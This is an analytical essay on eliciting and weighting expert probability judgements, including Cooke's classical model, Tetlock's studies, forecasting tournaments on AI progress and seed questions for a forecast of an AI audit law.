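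### The evidence from 49 studies

A fairer test uses questions that had no influence on the weights. Ideally these would be the target questions, but their answers are rarely known in time, so Cooke and colleagues split the seed questions. With ten seeds, they set the weights using eight and tested the combination on the other two, then averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing the eight.

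Across 49 commissioned studies since 2006, 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about two times in ten million.

Performance weights gave a slightly lower average calibration score than the simple average, 0.43 against 0.54, but their higher information scores more than offset this. In the earlier analysis of 33 of these studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling that score corresponds to about halving the width of the 90 per cent range.

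Each test on two seeds is crude. A combination scores 0.94 if the true answers fall in different middle bins, but only 0.19 if one falls in a middle bin and the other outside its 90 per cent range. The choice of score also matters, because the test rewards the same qualities as the weights do. But a different measure gives a similar result. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies, by Eggstaff and others, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of out-of-sample predictions.

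Performance weights improved the combined score more when one good expert received all the weight. In those studies, the score was typically 2.0 times the score with equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the others. The ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower. The number of experts and the number of seed questions had less effect.

This suggests that one person can sometimes do better than a panel's average, but analysts needed seed questions to identify that person. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so an expert chosen at random would probably have been badly calibrated.

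Weights based on so few questions can also be unstable. One of the 49 studies asked 20 experts about ice sheets and used 16 seed questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one of the 560 splits, and seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that their results support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

Colson and Cooke describe a study, called San Diego, in which performance weighting failed. It scored 0.61 on all ten seed questions, against 0.36 for equal weighting. But when they tested the weights on seed questions that had not been used to set them, performance weighting scored less than half as much as equal weighting. The best of the eight experts had a calibration score of only 0.03, so there was no well-calibrated expert to give more weight to.

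### Are the differences between experts real?

An expert may score well through luck, or badly because of tiredness or an unfortunate choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues attribute this concern to Winkler and others, and to Wilson. If the differences in experts' scores are only noise, weighting by past scores adds noise to the forecast.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts differ only by chance by scrambling the answers of each study's panel 1,000 times. With 15 experts, they dealt the 15 answers to the first seed question at random among 15 imaginary experts, then did the same for every other seed question, so each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. If real experts differ only by chance, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones.

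Real panels outscored their scrambled versions more often than chance would predict. In 20 of the 49 studies, the panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 per cent of its scrambled versions, while chance would produce about two or three such studies. In 31 studies, according to Resources, the best real expert beat at least 70 per cent of the best scrambled experts, where chance would give about 15. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences in scores might still be noise in about a fifth of the panels.

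The test shows that some experts consistently did better than others on the seeds. It doesn't entirely rule out tiredness as the cause, because someone who was tired throughout the session would also do consistently worse. Cooke and colleagues argue that if the differences are real, equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting. This doesn't follow, because ten seeds may measure real differences so poorly that equal weights do better, a possibility that only tests on new questions can rule out.

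### The dispute over testing

In 2008, Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weighting also works on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting beat the simple average in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found an advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

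Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replies that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80 per cent chance on every toss of a coin, and another gives it 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails, their records are equally good, so a simple form of performance weighting gives them equal weight and heads a 50 per cent chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's. The combination then gives heads a 68 per cent chance on the removed toss, and tails, the actual result, only 32 per cent.

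The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Each time, the expert who was wrong about the removed toss gains weight. Over all ten tosses, the combination assigns the actual results about a hundredth of the probability it would assign without this bias (0.32/0.5 to the tenth power). Cooke also reports a larger analysis that used many different splits, and performance weighting did better in 45 of its 62 studies.

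Bolger and Rowe doubt that ten seed questions can measure calibration well enough to set weights. Cooke's simulations partly support this doubt. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert. With five, the chance is 24 per cent. Such errors are uncommon enough for weighting to help on average, but an analyst with one panel can't tell whether one has occurred in that panel.

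A reply to Bolger and Rowe's *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) objects that they ignored extensive public data on how experts had performed. Bolger and Rowe answer in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments can settle whether weighting is useful. The 49 studies appeared to favour weighting, but they were commissioned work in which analysts chose the experts and seed questions for practical reasons. Cooke, who devised the weighting method, also co-wrote the main analyses in its favour. Independent researchers could run an experiment that fixes the weighting rule in advance and scores it on target questions that resolve later.

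Wilson raises a separate problem: experts tend to make the same mistakes. If two of three experts rely on the same newsletter, a simple average counts the newsletter twice. Performance weighting doesn't correct this, because it scores each expert separately and may give both of those experts a high weight.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured how much experts' errors overlap in 40 panels with 698 experts. He recorded where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If errors have the same variance and this correlation, the average of *n* forecasts is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + 0.39(*n* − 1)) independent ones. For 11 experts, the average panel size in Cooke's data on such studies, that is 2.2 independent forecasts. Even a very large panel would be equivalent to fewer than three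 independent experts, so an analyst may gain more by finding someone with different information than by adding another person who reads the same sources.

### Quantities and events

Most of this dispute is about the ranges experts give for quantities. Hanea and colleagues point out that all the evidence for performance weighting's advantage comes from questions that ask for such ranges. Its main benefit there is a narrower combined range. A probability for an audit law has no range to narrow, so performance weighting could help only by making the probability more accurate.

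Scoring experts on events also takes many more seed questions, and a short record can easily favour the wrong expert. Suppose ten independent events each have a true probability of 70 per cent. One expert says 70 per cent every time and another says 60. The second expert will still have the better Brier score 35 per cent of the time, or 22 per cent of the time with fifty events. With forecasts this close, though, the choice of weights would make little difference to the average.

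Researchers rarely have that many seed questions, so Hanea and colleagues tried weighting people by other signs of skill. These included quiz scores, the width of the ranges people gave around their probabilities, how many different reasons they offered and how much they changed their estimates after discussion. Several of these schemes did slightly better than a simple average on the 25 research findings, but Hanea and colleagues conclude that the results may not justify the extra work for participants.

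Forecasting tournaments provide the strongest evidence for weighting people by how well they forecast past events. Colson and Cooke note that the Good Judgment Project selected its "superforecasters" from thousands of volunteers by their results, which amounts to giving about 98 per cent of participants no weight. But a tournament record provides much more evidence than ten seed questions. Once selected, the superforecasters also worked in teams and updated their forecasts more often, so their later success doesn't show how much selection alone contributed.

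For a panel judging whether Congress will pass an audit law, a simple average is a reasonable default until each expert has forecast dozens of similar events. An analyst can also calculate the log-odds average. If the two averages are far apart, such as 27 and 14 per cent, it's worth asking the expert with the most extreme answer what they know that the others don't.

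## How have experts done on AI and policy questions that have been settled?

The largest body of evidence on political forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost twenty years asking experts for probabilities and comparing them with what happened. His questions were about governments, economies and policy, not AI, but they are closer to the audit question than most of the questions researchers have since asked about AI, which are mainly about how well models will do on tests.

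### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* gives a total of 28,000, about a third as many. A typical question had three possible answers, so the smaller total may count questions and the larger one probabilities.

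Collins describes the format of Tetlock's questions in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. An expert might divide ten points among three outcomes for a country's growth: below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. An answer of 2, 6 and 2 meant probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock asked them about their own fields and about others.

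The experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-third probability. They were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that the recent past will continue, and further behind statistical models. Neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made the forecasts noticeably better. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when the experts were 90 per cent confident of an event, it happened about 70 per cent of the time.

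That much overconfidence cancels out a lot of the benefit of an expert's knowledge. If events happen 70 per cent of the time and an expert gives them a 90 per cent chance, the expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as always saying 50 per cent. Saying 70 per cent would score 0.21.

Better forecasters differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin: "hedgehogs" explain most events with one big idea, while "foxes" combine many smaller ones and are quicker to admit doubt. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs, though still less accurate than the simple rules. They also changed their minds more when events surprised them. Tetlock calculated how much each expert should have changed their probabilities, given the odds they had stated earlier. Foxes made about 59 per cent of that change and hedgehogs about 19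 per cent.

Averaging forecasts helped hedgehogs more than foxes. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 per cent of individual hedgehogs, while the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70 per cent of individual foxes. An analyst who has to rely on one person can therefore lose more accuracy by not averaging if that person is a hedgehog.

However, foxes did worse when Tetlock split a question into many detailed scenarios. He asked whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possibilities divided by election results, referendums and the state of the economy. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Even after the foxes scaled their numbers back to 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. An expert who lists every route by which an audit law could pass may also end up with too high a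 total, so it is worth comparing the total with a single estimate made beforehand.

### Was the test fair?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the questions on which experts do best. One of Tetlock's rules for choosing questions was not to bother the experts too often with "dumb" ones, and Caplan took this to exclude matters on which a field already agrees. He added in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) that the answer categories helped the chimp, because Tetlock had already removed absurd possibilities. In the one major comparison with laypeople, Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts and also worse than the chimp.

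Caplan is probably right that the chimp was a poor standard, but the experts also lost to simple rules that faced the same questions and categories. For AI governance, the exclusion of easy questions matters less than it might seem. Analysts want probabilities for contested events, the kind Tetlock's experts struggled with, rather than for easy questions such as whether Congress will abolish copyright next month.

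Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) write in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that experts in Tetlock's earlier study had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, economic indicators and policy changes. They reject the popular reading that the study showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. An audit law is a policy change, so an expert forecasting one needs a good reason to move far from the base rate.

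The 2024 paper also scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. One set was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and another was about which borders would change.

| Questions | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, and not simply by predicting proliferation more often. When they put a country's chance of getting nuclear weapons above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the rest. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. This may be because a nuclear weapons programme takes years of preparation that specialists know how to recognise, while borders often change after a war or political collapse.

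These results come from very few people. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were proliferation specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, so people had to round small risks, and 65 per cent of all answers were zero. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* suggests that the good scores reflect both easy questions and unusually gifted professionals.

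AI legislation resembles both topics in some ways. Bills pass through committees and votes that a specialist can follow, much as an inspector follows a reactor programme. But a scandal or a deal between party leaders can suddenly revive or kill a bill. Tetlock's results therefore don't show whether a specialist in AI policy would have an advantage.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the subjects of these 38 as bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress, so the results concern technology and security more than law.

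Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
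| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. This gap is weaker evidence that specialist knowledge helped than it appears, because the outcomes are closely related. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that affected all four.

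The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

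Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

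Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such algorithms predict well. Many AI policy questions are also about unlikely events, because most bills fail.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, the largest improvement in the tournament. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat extending the trend. An analyst with one expert can't take a median across forecasters. Extending the trend did at least as well and doesn't require multiple forecasters, but it does require past data, such as the number of state AI laws passed each year.

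Epoch AI reviewed a different set of forecasts, from 421 people who predicted what would happen in AI during 2025. Most heard about the survey from the social media posts or newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. They were not a neutral sample, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Their median forecasts for benchmarks were fairly good. They predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, they predicted 88 per cent and the result was 80.9. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62 per cent and the result was 82. Some of them had argued that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it.

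They did worse on what happened outside the laboratories. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The total was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, so better data would have reduced the error but not eliminated it. Numbers that are a few months old in an expert's dossier can skew a forecast in the same way.

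The forecasters also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. The actual figure was about 0.6 per cent, up from about 0.4. This is the survey question closest to politics, since legislators respond to public concern. The people most worried about AI overestimated how quickly others would come to share their worry.

### A company's own risk ratings

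Four of the survey's questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gave its own models. These questions are about both capability and governance, because the company decides how to apply its rules.

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
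| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The forecasts on the three resolved questions have an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. Three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by. Forecasters who gave the second question a low probability mostly doubted that models could give non-experts useful help with such weapons, so their main error was about capability. Some also thought OpenAI had reasons not to report an increase.

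The question on persuasion has no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. A company can make a question unanswerable in this way whenever the resolution criteria depend on its own documents. An analyst who asks about company conduct should say in advance how the question will be resolved if the company rewrites the policy.

LEAP will eventually provide a longer record. Its organisers wrote in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that they looked forward to identifying the most accurate panellists and seeing what those panellists believed about other topics.

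### The record on laws

There is much less evidence on legislation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the US would enact a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026, and the question resolved No. The last crowd forecast before the question closed was 1 per cent. Metaculus users put the probability at 1 or 2 per cent on a similar question in autumn 2025.

At about the same time, Metaculus users gave a 10 per cent chance that the US would pass a law before 2026 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. If such a law would count as AI regulation, the two forecasts contradict each other, because the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The users may have had different definitions in mind, or different people may have answered the two questions.

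Two other Metaculus questions were about the EU's AI Act. *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (Schoenegger, 2021) opened in December 2021 and attracted 55 forecasters. Their final median was 30 May 2024, and the answer was 21 May. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) opened in October 2023, when the matter was still in dispute. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. The question resolved Yes in July 2024, with a final forecast of 99 per cent from 92 forecasters.

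These final forecasts were all close to the truth, but by then anyone following the news could have made them. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024, so by May only the last formal step remained. A federal law that hasn't passed either chamber by December will almost certainly not be in force by January. An analyst would like to know what the forecasters said a year earlier. Anyone building a record for a single expert should therefore save the forecasts made at fixed times, for example 12, 6 and 3 months before the deadline, and score each set separately.

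Metaculus has analysed a larger set, 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.207, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. Metaculus points out that this is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, and that a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But always saying 50 per cent is a low standard. If 30 per cent of the questions resolved Yes, giving every question a 30 per cent chance would have scored 0.21.

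The crowd did better on 88 questions about quantities than on the yes-or-no questions. Metaculus scored the quantity questions with a measure that amounts to averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, which is 44 per cent lower than the 0.172 for a flat distribution. On the yes-or-no questions, its score was only 17 per cent lower than the baseline's. This is another small reason to ask for dates and numbers where possible.

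The collection includes questions about laws, export bans and company strategies, but Metaculus didn't score them separately from questions about hardware or model performance. Much larger datasets have the same limitation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which crowds were broadly calibrated but systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

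The settled questions that are clearly about AI law concern only one American bill that nobody expected to pass and one European act that was nearly finished. The forecasts came from crowds, so they can't be used to score any individual specialist in AI policy.

### A set of possible seed questions

Analysts could build a longer record by using recent events as seed questions. An analyst working in December 2026 might start with these eight:

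1. Did the US enact a law that substantively regulates AI before 2026? No, by the RAND Forecasting Initiative's criteria.
2. Did Virginia's governor sign HB 2094, a bill on high-risk AI systems? No. Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025.
3. Did California enact a law on the transparency of frontier AI developers in 2025? Yes. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 that September.
4. Did Illinois enact a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers by the end of July 2026? Yes, according to Morrison Foerster.
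5. Did the EU postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems before 2 August 2026, when many of them were due to start? Yes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028.
6. Did OpenAI raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025? Yes, according to Epoch AI.
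7. How many cases of its own agents misbehaving had OpenAI published by 16 October 2026? Fortune counted 19.
8. How many critical safety incidents will California's first yearly summary cover? SB 53 requires developers to report such incidents and the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish summaries from 2027, so the answer is not yet known.

The questions on incidents need careful wording because the number of cases OpenAI chose to make public, 19, is a different measure from the number it reported to a regulator.

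Four of the six yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, although most AI bills fail. This is because laws that pass make the news, so an analyst who collects seed questions from memory will recall those first. An expert who overestimates the chance of new laws would score well on such a set. Caplan's complaint about Tetlock also applies, since the choice of questions partly determines which experts look good.

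A random sample would be fairer. The analyst could list every AI bill that passed one chamber of a state legislature in 2026, draw twenty at random, and ask the expert for the probability that each became law. The list would include bills that few people outside the state have heard of, and the share of them that became law would be the actual base rate for such bills.

### What the expert already knows

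A specialist in AI policy will remember most of the answers to questions 1 to 6. Suppose the expert knows five of them, answers those five with complete certainty, and gives 50 per cent for the sixth. The Brier score is 0.25 / 6 = 0.04, which is far better than Omar's 0.16 in the earlier example. This score shows that the expert follows the news, but the audit question requires a forecast.

Asking experts to set aside what they know doesn't solve the problem. According to Collins, many of Tetlock's experts misremembered their own written forecasts, later claiming to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they had. An expert trying to reconstruct what they would have said about SB 53 in January 2025 is unlikely to do better.

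Obscure questions reduce the risk that the expert remembers the outcome, but don't remove it. An expert who doesn't know whether a particular Montana bill passed may still half remember a headline, and the answer then mixes memory with judgement. Question 8 is the only one in the set whose answer nobody can remember. But the expert has no earlier summaries to work from on that question, so even a very good forecaster would have to give a wide range.

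### Outcomes with a common cause

California and Illinois passed laws covering the same few companies within a year of each other. Legislators copy each other's bills, and companies lobby against them with the same arguments. In July 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If it had kept the moratorium and the bill had passed in that form, the answers to questions 3 and 4 might both have been No. An expert who expected state laws to go ahead was therefore right on both questions for the same reason.

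If the expert's errors on the six yes-or-no questions had an average correlation of 0.2, the questions would be equivalent to 6 / (1 + 0.2 × 5) = 3 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for panels. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI policy, and six questions are too few to estimate it.

A veto in Virginia, a delay in Brussels and a rating by OpenAI have different causes, but the pace of AI progress could affect all three. Faster progress could make a company raise its risk ratings and make legislators more willing to act. The tournament's forecasts of four AI outcomes were all wrong for this kind of shared reason.

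### A new Congress

The seed questions all come from 2025 and 2026, but the audit question will be decided mainly in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). This makes the earlier failures a less reliable guide to whether an audit law will pass, though passage isn't certain because a bill still needs President Trump's signature or a veto override.

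Two invented experts, Nora and Sam, each forecast whether ten federal AI bills will pass in 2025 and 2026. Nora gives every bill a 2 per cent chance and Sam gives every bill 15. All ten fail, so Nora's Brier score is 0.0004 and Sam's is 0.0225, which makes Nora look like a much better forecaster. If they give the same answers for ten bills in the new Congress and three pass, Nora scores 0.29 and Sam 0.23. The ranking reverses even though neither expert knows any more or less than before.

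The forecasters who score well in a calm period may be those who most firmly expected calm. In 1997, Tetlock collected forecasts of nuclear war. Proliferation specialists gave it a 5 per cent chance within ten years, and the other forecasters gave it 13 per cent. There was no nuclear war, so over the 10- and 25-year forecasts the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

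The analyst could include seed questions about laws on other technologies, drawn both from years when one party controlled Congress and from years when control was divided. These are less similar to the target question, but they would show whether the expert changes the probabilities when political control changes. The expert should also explain how much the election moved the estimate for the audit law, because a forecast that stayed at exactly 30 per cent through November would be suspicious.

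### From months to years

Even an excellent record on questions that resolve within months may be weak evidence of accuracy on questions that take decades. The XPT's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term risk estimates to trust, but they found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100.

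Neither scoring the short-term questions nor discussion settled the dispute. Nobody knows yet which of the long-term estimates are right, so short-term skill may still carry over to them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that neither side had moved much after four months of exchanging arguments.

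A short-term question can help decide between two long-term views only if the people who hold them expect different answers. Suppose one expert thinks governments will eventually bring AI under control and another thinks they won't. If both expected the EU to postpone its high-risk duties, the answer to question 5 doesn't help show which of them is right. The analyst should ask each expert beforehand which events in the next year would change their mind, and use those as seeds.

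Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell over longer periods on both of their topics, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. The proliferation specialists kept their advantage in the 25-year forecasts. So skill can last for decades in a field where specialists understand what drives events, but the study covered only a handful of people and two topics, too few to show how common such fields are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the use of track records for long-range questions as an open problem and recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead.

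The federal audit question falls within that range, since its deadline is less than 13 months away. Forecasts of other bills, made about a year before their deadlines, would be suitable seeds. The question of whether governments will be able to control advanced AI in 2050 has no suitable seeds, because no question with a similar horizon will resolve in time to be useful.

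## What can seed questions do when there is only one expert?

In a panel, an expert's weight is their combined score divided by the sum of everyone's combined scores. With one expert, the sum is that same score, so the weight is 1 whether the score is 0.4 or 0.001, and performance weighting and equal weighting both return the expert's own answer. If the calibration score is below the cut-off, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the analyst has no forecast.

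The information score fails less visibly. Hanea and Nane call it a "group dependent measure", and without a group, the expert's own percentiles set the intrinsic range. Suppose the expert gives percentiles of 35, 80 and 180 for the number of staff in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office. These span 145, and the usual extension of 10 per cent at each end makes the intrinsic range 1.2 × 145 = 174. The percentiles divide that range into four bins, which cover 0.083, 0.259, 0.575 and 0.083 of it and give a score of 0.09.

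Now suppose the expert had answered 71, 80 and 100, a range one-fifth as wide. The intrinsic range also shrinks to a fifth, so the bins cover the same shares of it and the score is still 0.09. The share for the second bin, for example, is

(median − 5th percentile) ÷ (1.2 × (95th percentile − 5th percentile))

and dividing every distance by five leaves it unchanged. The score depends only on where the median lies within the range. To make the width count, the analyst has to fix the intrinsic range in advance.

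| Percentiles | Score if the expert's answer sets the range | Score on a range of 0 to 300 | Score on a range of 0 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 80, 180 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.59 |
| 71, 80, 100 | 0.09 | 1.87 | 3.00 |

The narrower answer now scores higher, but both scores depend heavily on the range the analyst picked. Cooke warns that information scores can't be rigorously compared across studies, because they depend on the intrinsic range and on the other experts. An analyst with one expert may as well report the width of the expert's range and compare it with how much the quantity has varied in the past.

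The calibration score can be calculated for a single expert. An analyst can use it, and the record of hits and misses behind it, to decide whether to rely on the expert, to correct the expert's answers, or to tell readers how far to trust those answers.

### Accepting or rejecting the expert

Most experts would fail a strict test, such as one requiring a calibration score of at least 0.05. About three-quarters of the 530 experts that Cooke and colleagues analysed scored lower than that, and so did 73 per cent of 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected from studies before 2006.

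Combinations of experts did far better. Hanea and Nane scored three combinations for each of 74 studies, one with equal weights and two with performance weights, and only 6.7 per cent of the 222 scores were below 0.05. This somewhat overstates how well calibrated the combinations were, because the analysts had set the performance weights using the same seed questions. Even so, an analyst who replaces a panel with one untested member is probably replacing a well-calibrated source with a badly calibrated one.

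A short test can't reliably detect overconfidence. Cooke simulated an expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain the truth only 60 per cent of the time. This expert scored below 0.05 in 36 per cent of tests with five seed questions and 54 per cent of tests with ten. Calleo found that perfectly calibrated experts fail a test with ten seed questions only about 3 per cent of the time.

Failing a test of ten seed questions is strong evidence that an expert is poorly calibrated, but passing is only weak evidence that they are well calibrated. Suppose 100 candidates are perfectly calibrated and another 100 are as overconfident as the expert in Cooke's simulation. About 97 of the calibrated candidates and 46 of the overconfident ones would pass. Almost a third of those who passed would therefore be badly overconfident, as would 54 of the 57 who failed. If three-quarters of the 200 candidates were overconfident,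 more than half of those who passed would be too.

More seed questions help, and asking them takes less time with one expert than with twelve. Cooke says in the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021) that a one-on-one session must not exceed four hours. An analyst with only one expert can hold a second session and ask thirty seed questions in total, which is enough to detect severe overconfidence but not most mild cases.

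An analyst with several experts can give no weight to an expert who scores poorly on the seed questions and rely on the rest. With only one expert, the analyst has to find someone else, correct the expert's answers or publish them with a warning.

### Reputation and testing

Analysts usually choose a lone expert by reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether this works. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants introduced themselves, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on factual questions from the field. They answered five to ten such questions, discussed their answers as a group and answered again.

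The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across workshops. It was high even in workshops where most participants had not met before and had heard each other speak for only about a minute. More experienced people generally got higher ratings.

But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Burgman and colleagues correlated them with the errors in each person's best guesses, so a negative correlation means that better-regarded people made smaller errors. The correlations were between −0.39 and 0.22 before discussion and between −0.47 and 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

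With 13 to 25 people in each workshop, only a fairly strong relationship would have been statistically significant. Nine of the twelve correlations were negative and their average was about −0.2, so reputation may be slightly informative, but a correlation of that size would account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in accuracy between people. Burgman and colleagues found at least one consistently accurate person in every group, but concluded that "the only way to identify them is to test participants". Only one of the 124 people who attended refused to let the researchers use their estimates, so reluctance to be tested may be less of an obstacle than analysts fear.

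The group's average estimate was about as accurate as the best-regarded person's or better, except in one workshop where that person came second overall and slightly beat the average. However, the comparison favours the group because it uses the group's average after discussion but the individual's answers from before it. Discussion made people more accurate in every workshop, so the best-regarded person might have improved too.

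### The best expert against a pool

An expert who has done well on seed questions is harder for a panel to beat, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* describes two studies, by Clemen and by Lin and Cheng, in which panels still did better. Combining the whole panel's judgments, with either equal or performance weights, outperformed using its best expert alone. In the paper's own study of three neurology specialists, all three combinations also beat the individual experts.

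In the 49 studies, one expert received all the weight only in panels where relying on that expert beat the other combinations on the seed questions. This may explain why performance weighting gained most in those panels, a finding that seems to conflict with the results above.

When Cooke picked the best-calibrated expert from each of 40 panels, the errors of these experts' medians averaged 6.3 times the true value. When he averaged the medians of everyone in a panel, the errors averaged about 23,000 times the true value, and an expert picked at random would have done about as badly. A few enormous misses produce these averages, including one forecast wrong by eight orders of magnitude, so testing experts helped here mainly by avoiding absurd answers.

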